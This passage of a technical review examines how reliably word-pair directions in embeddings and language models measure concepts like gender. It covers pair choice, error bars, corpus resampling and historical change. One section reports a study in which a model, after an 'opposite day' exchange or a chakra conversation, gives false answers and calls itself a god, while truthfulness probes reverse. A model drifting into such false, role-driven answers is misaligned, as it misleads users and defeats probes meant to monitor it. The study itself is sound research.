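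They used kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well the pairs agreed on whether a profession was male or female. With all vectors scaled to length one, kappa was 0.45, and all ten pairs gave the same label to only about a quarter of the professions. "Surgeon" was male with she–he and female with woman–man under RIPA, the measure Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed. Agreement was only 0.03, barely above chance, even between gal–guy and Gal–Guy, which differ only in capitalization.

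The choice of pair mattered more than the choice between RIPA and the score with unit-length vectors, which agreed at 0.83 when both used the same pair. Switching between man–woman and king–queen changed the side of 91 professions, or 28%, although Ethayarajh and colleagues had argued that RIPA is robust to swapping pairs with similar differences, such as these.

Zhang and colleagues also scored words whose gender is known or widely assumed. One list had 26 animal names, such as "lioness" and "rooster". The other had 58 words for traits that a 1974 psychological questionnaire treats as desirable in men or in women, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". The table gives the agreement (kappa) between the scores and the expected gender.

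| Pair | Animals | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| woman–man | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| girl–boy | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| mother–father | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| female–male | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Mean of all ten pairs | 0.42 | 0.17 |

For the animals, 0.54 means 20 of the 26 names were on the right side, and 0.08 means 14. The best pair for traits, mother–father, was one of the worst for animals. Perhaps its direction partly measures parenthood, which is associated with compassion but doesn't distinguish a hen from a rooster.

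Zhang and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the measured bias is an artefact of the measures, and that none of the measures is robust enough to capture social bias. The evidence for instability is strong, but counting how many professions change side exaggerates the instability, because a profession near zero can change side when its score hardly moves. The scores were also not centred, so zero may lie in a different place for each word pair.

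The sizes of the changes suggest that something of this kind happened. On average, 69% of swaps moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores of 48,000 common words. If two scores were unrelated and normally distributed with that standard deviation, they would differ by that much only 48% of the time. The professions' scores must therefore either vary more than those of ordinary words or have a different zero or scale for different word pairs. Rank correlations between the ten sets of scores would show how much of the disagreement remains after differences in zero and scale are removed.

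### What averaging does

Most researchers average the differences of several word pairs, which gives a much more stable direction than a single pair. Zhang and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.5 between the differences of the ten pairs. For differences between random words, the mean cosine was 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

Suppose each pair difference, scaled to length one, is the sum of a part common to all pairs and a part of its own, and that the pairs' own parts are unrelated to one another. If the mean cosine between two differences is c, the average of n differences has a cosine of about

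√(nc / (1 + (n − 1)c))

with the common part. For c = 0.5, a single pair has a cosine of 0.71 with the common part, an angle of 45 degrees. The average of ten pairs has a cosine of 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. Two separate lists of ten such pairs would give directions with a cosine of about 0.91 to each other, compared with 0.5 for two single pairs.

A longer list doesn't help, however, against an off-target difference that most of the pairs have in common.

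### Where published word lists come from

The words that define a direction are often called seed words. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists of them from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven papers reused lists from earlier bias research, seven extracted words from a corpus, six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences, and five chose words by hand. Fewer used dictionaries, online workers or population data such as the US census. Some papers used several sources, and some did not explain their choice.

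Several lists contain the association they are supposed to test. One list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether women are associated with domestic work would partly compare female words with female words. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", which builds in a judgement about weight and age. A list of unpleasant words includes "cancer", which some corpora may mention more often with certain groups for reasons other than prejudice.

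The choice of word list can change a study's conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history books and biographies. They then compared several published lists of female words with a list of unpleasant words. Some lists showed no clear difference between the two kinds of reviews, while others showed a large one. A scholar asking which reviews portray women more negatively could get different answers depending on the list.

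Antoniak and Mimno propose a measure called coherence to detect poor lists. They compute a direction from two lists, rank the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity with it, and take the absolute difference between the two lists' average ranks, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Female and male words for relatives, such as "sister" and "brother", scored 0.91. Another pair of gender lists, with words such as "countrywoman" and "sororal" on the female side, scored only 0.38. Lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans scored 0.05, unsurprisingly, since "Harris" and "Robinson" appear on both.

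Low coherence is a useful warning, but high coherence shows only that the two lists differ, possibly in more than the intended concept. The lists define the direction, so they tend to end up far apart on it. Antoniak and Mimno also generated lists from random words and their nearest neighbours, and a list of words for shops and restaurants had a coherence of 1.00 with a list of words for sports.

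### Choosing pairs with parallel differences

Boutyline and Johnston proposed a criterion for individual pairs in 2023. They call it PairDir, and it measures how parallel the pair differences are. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i, one can compute this as its mean cosine with the others,

(1/(n − 1)) Σ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ), summed over all j other than i,

and average over all pairs to get a value for the list. Boutyline and Johnston report that PairDir predicts an axis's accuracy better than other reliability measures. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) uses a similar mean for word analogies and compares it with the value for shuffled pairs.

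text2map's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a guide to a package for the statistics language R, applies PairDir to eight soft–hard pairs from Kozlowski and colleagues, using the Google News embedding.

| Pair | PairDir |
|---|---|
| soft–hard | 0.30 |
| softest–hardest | 0.26 |
| softer–harder | 0.23 |
| supple–tough | 0.19 |
| fluffy–firm | 0.14 |
| pliable–rigid | 0.12 |
| mushy–solid | 0.11 |
| delicate–dense | 0.00 |
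| Average | 0.17 |

With an average of 0.17 and eight pairs, the averaging formula gives a cosine of 0.79 between the softness direction and the common part, an angle of about 38 degrees. This makes the softness direction much less certain than one estimated from ten gender pairs.

The criterion correctly flags "delicate" and "dense", which aren't opposites. To replace "delicate", Boutyline and Johnston tried about 100,000 words, kept the 100 with the highest PairDir, and looked among these for a word whose meaning suited the scale. Checking the meaning is essential because unsuitable words can also score well. In a text2map demonstration with 100 random words, "vomitous"–"dense" scored 0.06 and "telephoto"–"dense" 0.04, both better than "delicate"–"dense".

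These small positive values may arise simply because the demonstration added each random pair to the original eight, so "dense" appeared in two pairs. Two differences that share a word have a cosine of 0.5 if the other words are unrelated and all vectors have the same length. The shared word alone would therefore give an average of 0.06 over the eight original pairs.

The criterion also favours near-duplicates, and the three best pairs in the table are forms of the same two adjectives. "Hard" can also mean "difficult", as can "harder" and "hardest" in their comparative and superlative forms, but "firm" and "rigid" don't have this sense. A list chosen only for its PairDir could therefore shift towards the contrast between easy and difficult. Parallel differences make the direction reproducible, but people still have to check what the pairs have in common.

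Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues, in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026), instead test a list on simulated documents. The first documents contain only words from the list, and later ones replace more and more of these with other words. They then regress each document's similarity to the concept on how much of the list it contains, and use the slope as the reliability coefficient. This test is closer than PairDir to how projections are used to score whole documents. But a consistent list of words for the wrong concept could also produce a steep slope, so they were right to also check the coefficient against expert ratings.

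### Words that a model splits into pieces

When a direction is made from a language model's unembedding vectors, each word in a pair must be a single token. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the pair "prince"–"princess" can't be used, however well it represents gender. The remaining pairs are mostly common words, and a model with a different vocabulary allows a different list. Two models can therefore give different scores partly because their directions come from different words.

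Even a word that is a single token can add an unrelated language to the direction. For example, "est" is also a piece of "estuary", so a French–Spanish pair that includes it brings in some English.

Adding up the vectors of a word's pieces doesn't solve the problem, because the model predicts the pieces one after another. Suppose "prince" is a single token. The log-odds of "princess" over "prince" after a text x are then

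λ(x) · (γ(prin) − γ(prince)) + log P(cess | x, prin).

The first term is a dot product with the context embedding, as in Park and colleagues' theorem. The second term depends on a new context embedding, which the model computes after processing "prin", so in general no single direction applied to λ(x) gives the sum.

To get around this, researchers can represent a word by a frame, the ordered list of its tokens' vectors, instead of one vector. For "princess", the frame is γ(prin) followed by γ(cess). They can then average the frames of words for the same concept and compare other frames with the result. This lets them use many more words and keeps the order of the tokens. But it needs a rule for comparing words with different numbers of tokens, and a token doesn't always have a meaning of its own. "Prin" can also begin "principal", so its vector reflects that use too.

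Researchers can also compute the direction from activations, the vectors the model produces as it processes text. They write pairs of sentences that differ only in using "prince" or "princess", run the model on each, and subtract the vectors at the last piece of the word or at the end of the sentence. The model has already processed "prin" when it reaches "cess", so the vector at "cess" can represent the whole word. The method also works for concepts that no single word expresses.

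The result depends on the sentences, the layer and the position of the token. Averaging over many sentences reduces the effect of the choice of sentences. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, built their axes by averaging words' vectors over contexts in the language model BERT. They also had to address the problem that opposites tend to have similar vectors, so noise easily obscures the difference between them.

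Activation differences also estimate the direction used to change a text rather than the one used to read it. If scores change when a researcher switches from unembedding vectors to activations, the cause may be this difference rather than unreliable word pairs.

### Four ways to compute the direction

Researchers can compute the direction from the same words in several ways. In *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024) expect the mean of the pair differences, the difference of means and the first principal component to give similar results in most cases. The results can differ, as they do for the invented words. Their first coordinate is gender and their second is rank, with "man" at (1, 2), "woman" at (3, 2), "king" at (1, 5) and "queen" at (3, 6). A perfect gender direction would point along (1, 0).

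| Method | Words | Direction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of differences | man–woman, king–queen | (2, 0.5) | 14° |
| Mean of differences | man–queen, king–woman | (2, 0.5) | 14° |
| First principal component | man–woman, king–queen | (1, 0.27) | 15° |
| First principal component | man–queen, king–woman | (1, 8.6) | 83° |
| Difference of means | all except "king" | (2, 2) | 45° |
| Maximum-margin probe | all four | (1, 0) | 0° |

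**The mean of the differences** assumes that everything except the concept cancels across the pairs. Any other difference that points the same way in every pair stays in the result. How the words are paired does not affect the mean, as the second row shows.

**The difference of means** doesn't need pairs, so the two lists can have different lengths. With the same words, it gives the same direction as the mean of the differences. But the lists must be balanced in everything except the concept. Leaving out "king" makes the male list lower in rank and tilts the direction by 45 degrees. A word can be left out by accident when a tokeniser splits it but not its counterpart on the other list. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) adds that the subtraction treats both ends as equally informative, which is doubtful for race if writers treat white people as the norm and rarely mention that they are white.

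Bolukbasi and colleagues used the **first principal component** to find their 2016 gender direction. For each of the ten pairs, they subtracted the midpoint between the two words from both words. This leaves two opposite arrows, each half as long as the difference between the words. The gender direction is the line along which the 20 arrows vary most. Since every arrow has an opposite, their average is zero, so the centring that usually precedes this analysis doesn't remove the gender contrast.

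One component explained most of the variance for these pairs, and Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as evidence for a single gender direction. Zhang and colleagues' mean cosine of 0.5 leads to a similar figure. If ten differences are equally long and have this mean cosine, the first component explains at least (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 of their variance, or 55%, compared with 10% if they are all perpendicular. A component has no sign, so researchers have to choose which end is female, for example by checking where "she" lies.

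Unlike the mean, this method depends on how the words are paired. Pairing "man" with "queen" and "king" with "woman" gives differences of (2, 4) and (2, −3). Rank rises in one pair and falls in the other, so it nearly cancels in the mean. It doesn't cancel in a principal component, which is unaffected by the sign of each difference and follows the larger variation. The "gender" direction is then almost entirely rank, although it explains 76% of the variance. A large share of variance therefore shows that the differences lie along a common line, but not that this line represents the concept.

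Antoniak and Mimno found that real embeddings are also sensitive to how the words are paired. One component clearly dominated when the ten gender pairs were matched correctly, but not after they were shuffled. For pairs about social class, such as "richest"–"poorest", the first component explained more variance after shuffling than before.

**A trained probe** uses labels instead of pairs. One common type, the maximum-margin classifier, places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest words on either side. In the example, it finds the pure gender direction because both male words lie at 1 and both female words at 3, whatever their rank. A probe can therefore discard an off-target difference that the other methods keep.

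A probe needs far more data to do this reliably. With 300 coordinates, it can match almost any labels for 20 words, so perfect separation of the training words is no evidence that it has found the concept. The directions that Erk and Apidianaki fitted to ratings alone had the same problem. A probe's direction also differs from the difference of means when the coordinates vary together within each class, as in the earlier example of reviews and their length.

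For a short list of carefully matched pairs, the mean of the differences is usually the safest choice, since it has no settings and doesn't depend on the matching. A probe is better suited to large, varied sets of labelled texts. If the methods disagree strongly, the words probably differ in something besides the concept, which is worth identifying.

### An error bar from the pairs

Researchers can estimate how much a score depends on the choice of pairs by leaving out one pair at a time and computing the score again. This requires no new data. If s₁, …, sₙ are the scores without each of the n pairs and s̄ is their mean, the jackknife estimate of the standard error is

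√( ((n − 1)/n) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² ).

Suppose the invented vocabulary has two more pairs, boy–girl with the difference (2, −1) and uncle–aunt with (1, 2). Averaging these with (2, 0) for man–woman and (2, 1) for king–queen gives a mean difference of (1.75, 0.5). The table gives the scores of "nurse" and "engineer", centred on the same average as before, (2, 3.75).

| Pair left out | nurse | engineer | nurse minus engineer |
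|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | −0.69 | 0.96 |
| man–woman | 0.19 | −0.74 | 0.93 |
| king–queen | 0.34 | −0.64 | 0.98 |
| boy–girl | 0.04 | −0.81 | 0.86 |
| uncle–aunt | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Standard error** | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The score of "nurse" is 0.27 with a standard error of 0.30, so these pairs don't show whether the word is more female than the average of the reference set. But "nurse" is clearly more female than "engineer", with a difference of 0.96 and a standard error of 0.10. The comparison is much more certain because both words have the same rank, so their scores move together when a new list of pairs tilts the direction towards rank. Similarly, the order of two professions that Zhang and colleagues scored could be stable even if the signs of their scores are not.

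Bootstrapping is an alternative that gives an interval directly. The researcher draws n pairs at random from the list of n, allowing repeats, and computes the direction and the score. After, say, 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The interval is crude with only four pairs, because one draw in 64 consists of the same pair four times. The method works better with longer lists, such as Park and colleagues' 35 pairs for French and Spanish.

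Both methods assume that the pairs are independent, but near-duplicate pairs are not. For example, she–he, her–his and herself–himself are three forms of one contrast. Leaving out only one of them barely changes the direction and makes the error bar too short, so it is better to leave out or resample all three together.

The error bar estimates how much the score would vary with other pairs of the same kind. It doesn't include the variation from training the embedding on a different corpus, or errors that all the pairs share, such as a difference in frequency.

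## Re-estimating the direction from other corpora

A concept direction depends on the training corpus as well as the list of word pairs. The same ten gender pairs give different directions in embeddings trained on newspapers and on novels, because the pair words have different vectors in each. Leaving out one pair at a time doesn't reveal this variation. To measure it, researchers have to keep the same pairs and re-estimate the direction in embeddings trained on other corpora.

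Researchers can change the training corpus, the estimation set or the scored texts. In a word embedding, a different training corpus changes both the scored word's vector and the direction. In a language model, the scored text matters more, because a sentence's vector also depends on all the text before it.

### How a correlation gets into the vectors

In the earlier example, 70% of the French texts in a collection are about men, compared with 50% of the Spanish ones. This imbalance shifts a difference of means towards texts about men. Park and colleagues argue that using pairs such as "année" and "año" should avoid this. But the vectors of these words also come from text, so they can contain the same imbalance if the training corpus has it.

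Ethayarajh and colleagues' formula shows how this happens in a word embedding. Imagine a corpus, half French and half Spanish, in which every man is called David and every woman Sofia. Men are 70% of the people in the French text and 50% of those in the Spanish. "Année" and "año" are equally common in their own languages, whoever the text is about. "David" therefore makes up 1.4 times as large a share of the words near "année" as of those near "año". Its score on the step from "año" to "année" is proportional to log(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, and the score of "Sofia" is proportional to log(0.3/0.5), or −0.51. On this measure, "David" counts as French and "Sofia" as Spanish, although both names occur in both languages. Adding more word pairs doesn't help, because every French word in this corpus appears near "David" more often than its Spanish counterpart does.

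Much the same can happen in a language model. If a text consists only of the name "David", a model that predicts this corpus well should give odds of 7 to 5 that the next words are French, and after "Sofia", odds of 5 to 3 that they are Spanish. The log-odds of French are again 0.34 and −0.51. Once the text contains a few French words, the name makes almost no difference to the predictions, so training does little to strengthen or weaken its effect. Training determines only the dot product of the direction and the context embedding, so attributing the error to one or the other is partly a matter of convention.

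Park and colleagues' causal inner product uses the covariance of the vectors over the whole vocabulary. It counts each token once, so the French word "homme" (man) doesn't outweigh "femme" (woman) even if it occurs far more often. But equal weighting doesn't change the vectors, so any imbalance that "année" (year) picked up in training remains. The vocabulary also depends on word frequency in running text, because tokenisers usually keep frequent words whole and split rare ones. A corpus mostly about men may therefore produce more whole tokens for masculine words.

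Word pairs thus protect against an unbalanced estimation set, but not against an unbalanced training corpus. One could measure the remaining effect by training two models on corpora that differ only in how often the French texts are about men, then computing the direction from the same pairs in each. Park and colleagues used a model that was already trained, but word embeddings take little enough compute to retrain many times.

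### Resampling the documents

In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) retrained embeddings on six collections about as large as those historians and social scientists work with. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Collection | Documents | Words per document | Total words (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, sports, 2000 | 8,786 | 708 | 6.2 |
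| *New York Times*, music, 2000 | 3,666 | 715 | 2.6 |
| Reddit, AskScience | 331,635 | 44 | 14.6 |
| Reddit, AskHistorians | 63,578 | 66 | 4.2 |
| US appeals court, 4th Circuit | 5,368 | 2,281 | 12.2 |
| US appeals court, 9th Circuit | 9,729 | 2,108 | 20.5 |

Fifty embeddings were trained in each of three settings. The first kept the documents and their order the same, so any variation came from random steps in the training. The second changed the order. The third used a bootstrap sample of the documents, which leaves out about 37% of them.

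Resampling the documents increased the variation in word similarities for skip-gram, GloVe and two older methods. The variation was larger for smaller collections and for longer documents. In some cases, the lists of the ten words closest to a given word had no word in common between two samples.

In the 9th Circuit opinions, for example, the words closest to "pregnancy" in one sample included "viability", "abortion" and "fetus". In another, they included "surgery", "incarceration" and "visit". A legal scholar with only one of these embeddings might conclude that the judges associate pregnancy mainly with abortion law, or mainly with prisons.

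Antoniak and Mimno measured cosines between words. Projection scores may be more stable. When all vectors have length one, a word's score on a direction defined by a single pair is proportional to the difference between two cosines, such as cos(nurse, she) − cos(nurse, he). Suppose resampling gives each cosine a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.07. But if a document that moves "nurse" towards "she" also tends to move it towards "he", the errors partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.8 between them, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.03.

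Using more pairs doesn't remove the error in the scored word's own vector. If a different sample of documents changes that vector by e, the word's score changes by e · u, no matter how many pairs were used to estimate u. So a score can have a small error bar when the error is computed from the pairs, and still depend heavily on which documents were in the corpus.

Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over many bootstrap samples, which gave stable results in every case they tested. A stable average can still be inaccurate. The average of 50 embeddings trained on samples of the same 3,666 music articles would hardly change with another 50 samples, but it could change with another year's articles. The spread across the samples estimates the uncertainty from the choice of articles, so researchers should report it with the average.

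Researchers should also resample whole documents instead of single sentences. A defendant's name may occur a hundred times in one court opinion and nowhere else. Resampling whole opinions leaves that case out of some samples, which shows how much a score depends on it. If single sentences are resampled, nearly every sample includes some from the case, which largely hides that dependence.

### Tracing a score to single documents

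Resampling shows how much a score varies, but not which documents are responsible. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each document contributes to the score. They used two corpora, Simple English Wikipedia (about 29,000 articles and 17 million words) and the *New York Times* from 1987 to 2007 (1.4 million articles and 976 million words), and measured two associations by the WEAT effect size. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the effect size over embeddings that differ only in their random starting point.

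| Corpus | Science with men, arts with women | Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Simple English Wikipedia | 0.96 ± 0.15 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |
| *New York Times* | 1.14 ± 0.12 | 1.32 ± 0.06 |

The association between instruments and pleasantness is strong in the newspaper vectors and absent in the Wikipedia vectors. The corpus may not be the only reason for the difference, because the newspaper vectors have 200 dimensions and the Wikipedia vectors only 75.

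The obvious way to measure a document's contribution is to remove it and train the embedding again. That would mean 1.4 million training runs for the newspaper, and the random variation between runs would hide the effect of a typical article anyway. Brunet and colleagues used a shortcut for GloVe embeddings. GloVe counts how often words i and j occur near each other, Xᵢⱼ, and then finds the vectors that minimise

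J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)².

Here wᵢ is the vector of word i, uⱼ is the vector of word j in its role as a neighbour, bᵢ and cⱼ are constants, and f gives more weight to common combinations. The counts for the corpus are the sum of the counts for its documents, so removing a document means subtracting its counts. If the neighbour vectors and the constants stay fixed, one can update each word's vector separately:

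w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ (g̃ᵢ − gᵢ).

The vector gᵢ is the gradient of word i's part of J at the old vector wᵢ with the original counts, and g̃ᵢ is the same gradient with the reduced counts. Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives. Training has brought gᵢ to about zero, and the update moves the word's vector to roughly where the gradient with the reduced counts would be zero. Comparing the effect sizes before and after the update gives the document's contribution.

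To check the shortcut, Brunet and colleagues removed sets of documents and retrained the embeddings. The predicted and actual effect sizes agreed closely, with r² between 0.986 and 0.997, although the shortcut underestimated the change when an association reversed. They also compared the shortcut with a simpler method that picks documents by their effect on the word counts. The table shows how much the association of science with men fell in Simple English Wikipedia after they removed the documents each method picked. A fall of more than 100% means the association reversed.

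| Documents removed | Picked by the shortcut | Picked by word counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 4% |
| 30 | 57% | 23% |
| 100 | 147% | 50% |
| 300 | 187% | 67% |

Removing 1,000 *New York Times* articles, or 0.07% of the total, reversed the association. With another embedding method, word2vec, removing the 10,000 most influential articles lowered the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11.

The association is robust to random gaps in the corpus but not to the loss of a few particular articles, so these results don't mean that it is a product of chance. When Brunet and colleagues removed randomly chosen documents, the effect size differed significantly from the original for only 2 of 36 sets, about what one would expect by chance at the 5% level. But an archive can lose influential articles without anyone selecting them for their effect. Several of the articles that most strengthened the association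 were obituaries of male astronomers, so a researcher who leaves out obituaries may change the result.

Part of the reason is that the word lists contain rare words. "Astronomy" is the rarest of the science words and "hers" the rarest of the female words, and many of the most influential articles dealt with astronomy or contained "hers". Suppose one article supplies 20 of the 100 occurrences of a word near "she". Removing the article lowers the logarithm of that count by 0.22. If the word had 10,000 such occurrences, removing the same 20 would lower the logarithm by only 0.002.

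Brunet and colleagues also projected the science and arts words onto a gender direction built from eight male and eight female words. Removing the 10,000 most influential articles shifted the scores the way they expected, and the scores of rarer words tended to change more. Projection scores are also sensitive to a small share of the documents, so researchers should check whether a finding holds without the rarest words.

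Some of the most influential articles contained some of the male or female words and synonyms of the science or arts words, but none of the science or arts words themselves. Searching the corpus for the words on the lists would therefore miss some of the influential articles.

### Comparing online communities

Some research studies the differences between corpora. In *SemAxis*, An, Kwak and Ahn compared Reddit communities, most of which are too small to train a good embedding. An embedding trained only on a forum for Bernie Sanders supporters solved 42% of a standard set of word analogies. They therefore trained a reference embedding on 20 million comments from many forums, which solved 68%. They then continued training it separately on each forum's comments until the words' scores stabilized, after about ten passes.

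As expected, "God" and "pray" scored as more holy in the forum for Christians than in the one for atheists. But "immigration" and "minorities" scored as more positive among supporters of Donald Trump than among supporters of Sanders. When the researchers read the comments, they found that Trump supporters often wrote that they "agree" with or "support" a ban on immigration. The positive words were about the ban, so the score was a misleading measure of attitudes to immigration. On an axis from disrespect to respect, most of the words for minority groups scored lower among Trump supporters.

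These comparisons are suggestive at best. The numerical tests in *SemAxis* cover only the sentiment axis, and they measure how well it ranks words in general English and on Twitter, not whether it detects differences between communities. The researchers judged differences between communities by whether they matched expectations. A stricter test would pool the comments from two forums, split them at random into two halves, and repeat the training on each half. Repeating this many times would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

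Starting from a shared embedding also makes some differences between forums look too small. A word that a forum seldom uses keeps nearly the vector it had in the reference embedding. Two forums that use such a word very differently can therefore have almost the same score for it, because neither has enough text to change the vector.

### A century of books and newspapers

Historians can't survey people of the past, but they can compare scores with records from the time. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used a separate embedding for each decade of the 20th century, trained on American books and other historical texts, and compared occupations with the US census. They measured how much closer a word is to the average female vector f than to the average male vector m. This is nearly a projection, because

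‖w − m‖² − ‖w − f‖² = 2w · (f − m) + ‖m‖² − ‖f‖²,

and only the first term on the right depends on the word w. They used the distances without squaring them, so the two measures rank words similarly but not identically.

In an embedding of Google News, occupations' scores correlated with the share of their workers who were women in 2015 (r² = 0.46). For the historical embeddings, the correlation was significant in every decade from 1910 to 1990. Occupations with equal numbers of women and men scored close to zero, so zero is meaningful here, unlike in most other studies. The scale was also similar across decades, with a score of −0.05 corresponding to an occupation in which about 12% of the workers were women.

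This is good evidence that the scores follow gender within each decade, but weaker evidence that they measure change. If nurses were mostly women and engineers mostly men throughout the century, scores that never changed would also correlate with the census in every decade. Garg and colleagues show that the average score of the occupations moved towards women from the 1950s to the 1990s, as did the share of women in them. But two series that rise over the same few decades always correlate, whether or not one measures the other. The evidence would be stronger if the occupations that gained the most women also had the largest changes in score.

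The scores also seem to follow stereotypes more closely than employment. Online workers rated how strongly people associate each occupation with women or men, and their ratings had an r² of 0.66 with the scores. When Garg and colleagues entered both the ratings and the census figures in one regression, only the ratings remained significant. The scores also correlated with ratings of 230 adjectives that psychologists collected in 1977 and 1990. The p-values were below 0.0002, but with 230 adjectives a correlation of about 0.25 is enough to produce a p-value that low.

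Kozlowski and colleagues compared scores for gender, class and race with survey responses, and report that the scores reflect widely shared associations. They also used labelled historical data, which matters because a survey of living people can't validate scores for 1900. Without such data, relying on scores for early periods means assuming that the method works equally well on older books.

### Telling apart changes in the word, the axis and the texts

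A word's score can change between decades because the word's vector has moved, the axis has moved, or the corpus contains a different mix of texts.

The word "gay" shows why researchers need to separate changes in a scored word from changes in the words that define the axis. Kozlowski and colleagues cite research by Kulkarni and co-workers in which the nearest neighbours of "gay" changed over the 20th century from words like "cheerful" and "frolicsome" to words like "lesbian" and "bisexual". If "gay" is the scored word, this change is the finding. But if a researcher uses "gay" and "sad" as a pair to measure happiness, the axis changes, and every other word's score may change with it.

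The word chosen for a group can also affect the result. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* trained one embedding for each year of the *New York Times*. In 2015, the closest words to "gay" included "interracial" and "couples", while the closest to "homosexual" included "premarital" and "bestiality". Tracking only one of these words would give a misleading picture of how the newspaper wrote about gay people.

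A change in the direction can hide a change in a word's vector. In the invented vocabulary, suppose the centred vector of "nurse" is (0.5, −0.75) in 1950 and (0.3, −0.75) in 1990, so the word has become less female. In 1950, "queen" ranks above "king", which tilts the direction to (2, 0.5). By 1990 the two have the same rank, and the direction is (2, 0). The table gives the score for each combination of vector and direction.

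| | Direction from 1950 | Direction from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" in 1950 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "Nurse" in 1990 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The score falls by about 0.2 when either decade's direction is used for both decades. When each decade is scored with its own direction, the score is 0.30 both times, and a study that used this method would conclude that nothing had changed.

Computing the mixed scores requires aligning the embeddings first, because the coordinates of a trained embedding are arbitrary. Rotating all its vectors together leaves every dot product the same. Scores within one decade are therefore comparable with scores within another, but a word from 1990 has no meaningful score on a direction from 1950 until the two embeddings are aligned. Researchers usually choose words they assume have kept their meanings, then rotate one embedding to bring each word's two vectors as close together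 as possible. If many of those words have changed meaning, the rotation cancels out part of the change. *SemAxis* instead continues training from a shared embedding.

Researchers can also check the axis without rotating anything by scoring words that should not have changed, such as "grandmother" and "uncle", if those words are not in the pairs that define the axis. If their scores change as much as the score for "nurse", the axis or its zero point has probably moved. Using several separate lists of pairs also helps, because a word whose meaning has changed then affects only one list.

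The mix of texts in a corpus can change a word's score even if the word and the axis are stable within each kind of text. Suppose "nurse" scores 0.6 in novels and 0.2 in medical books, and its score in a mixed corpus is roughly the weighted average. If novels grow from a quarter to half of the corpus, the score rises from 0.3 to 0.4, although neither novelists nor doctors have changed how they write about nurses. Researchers can test for this by training a separate embedding for each genre, or by drawing the same proportion of each genre in every decade. The second method also lets them keep the amount of text constant, which matters because noise and word frequency affect the scores too.

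### Language-model directions in other contexts

Most researchers cannot retrain a large language model, but they can estimate a direction from one kind of text and test it on another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction estimated from short prompts still works late in a conversation, mainly using Google's Gemma 3 27B.

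They used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. After each question they added one of the two answers, recorded the vector at that answer, and trained a linear probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To measure how well the direction works, they subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's score for each question and summed the differences. This sum, which they call the margin, is negative when wrong answers score as more factual than right ones on average.

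The direction separated right from wrong answers cleanly when nothing came before the question. When the question followed a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives two false answers, the margin of right over wrong answers became negative. A direction for ethical against unethical answers also reversed, and both results held in another model, Qwen3 14B. These directions apparently measured which answer fit the context, which in ordinary prompts is the true or ethical one.

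Lampinen and colleagues therefore added questions with the opposite-day exchange to the training set, so that the probe's direction had to work both with and without it. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model is conscious, and another in which the model talks about the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin still became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, though it stayed positive for general science questions. The table shows how often the model's own answers were correct, which is measured separately from the margin.

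| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The model's answers changed along with its vectors, so the direction may still correctly show what the model treats as true in its current role. Two other results fit this reading. When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the margin for the relevant questions went back and forth with the role. Science-fiction stories, which the prompt clearly presented as fiction, changed the margin much less. Even so, a researcher can't use the score alone to tell whether a statement is true, because a high score means "true" in one context and "false" in another.

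In the consciousness conversation, the scores of all answers also shifted towards the non-factual side. Centring the scores separately for each context would correct this shift, but not the reversal.

The stable results for general facts are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by the probe's accuracy on general questions in these same conversations. This favours layers where the probe remains accurate. However, the pattern was similar in most layers where the probe worked at all.

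Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels, gave less stable directions. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of the general questions correctly without a conversation. After a conversation, these directions often did worse than chance even on the general questions.

The researchers tested only a few conversations and chose some for their dramatic content. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change. The experiments are strong evidence that a direction can reverse, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary texts. Someone scoring long company reports could check for a reversal by placing the same labelled sentences near the beginning and end of a report and comparing their scores.

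### What a study should report

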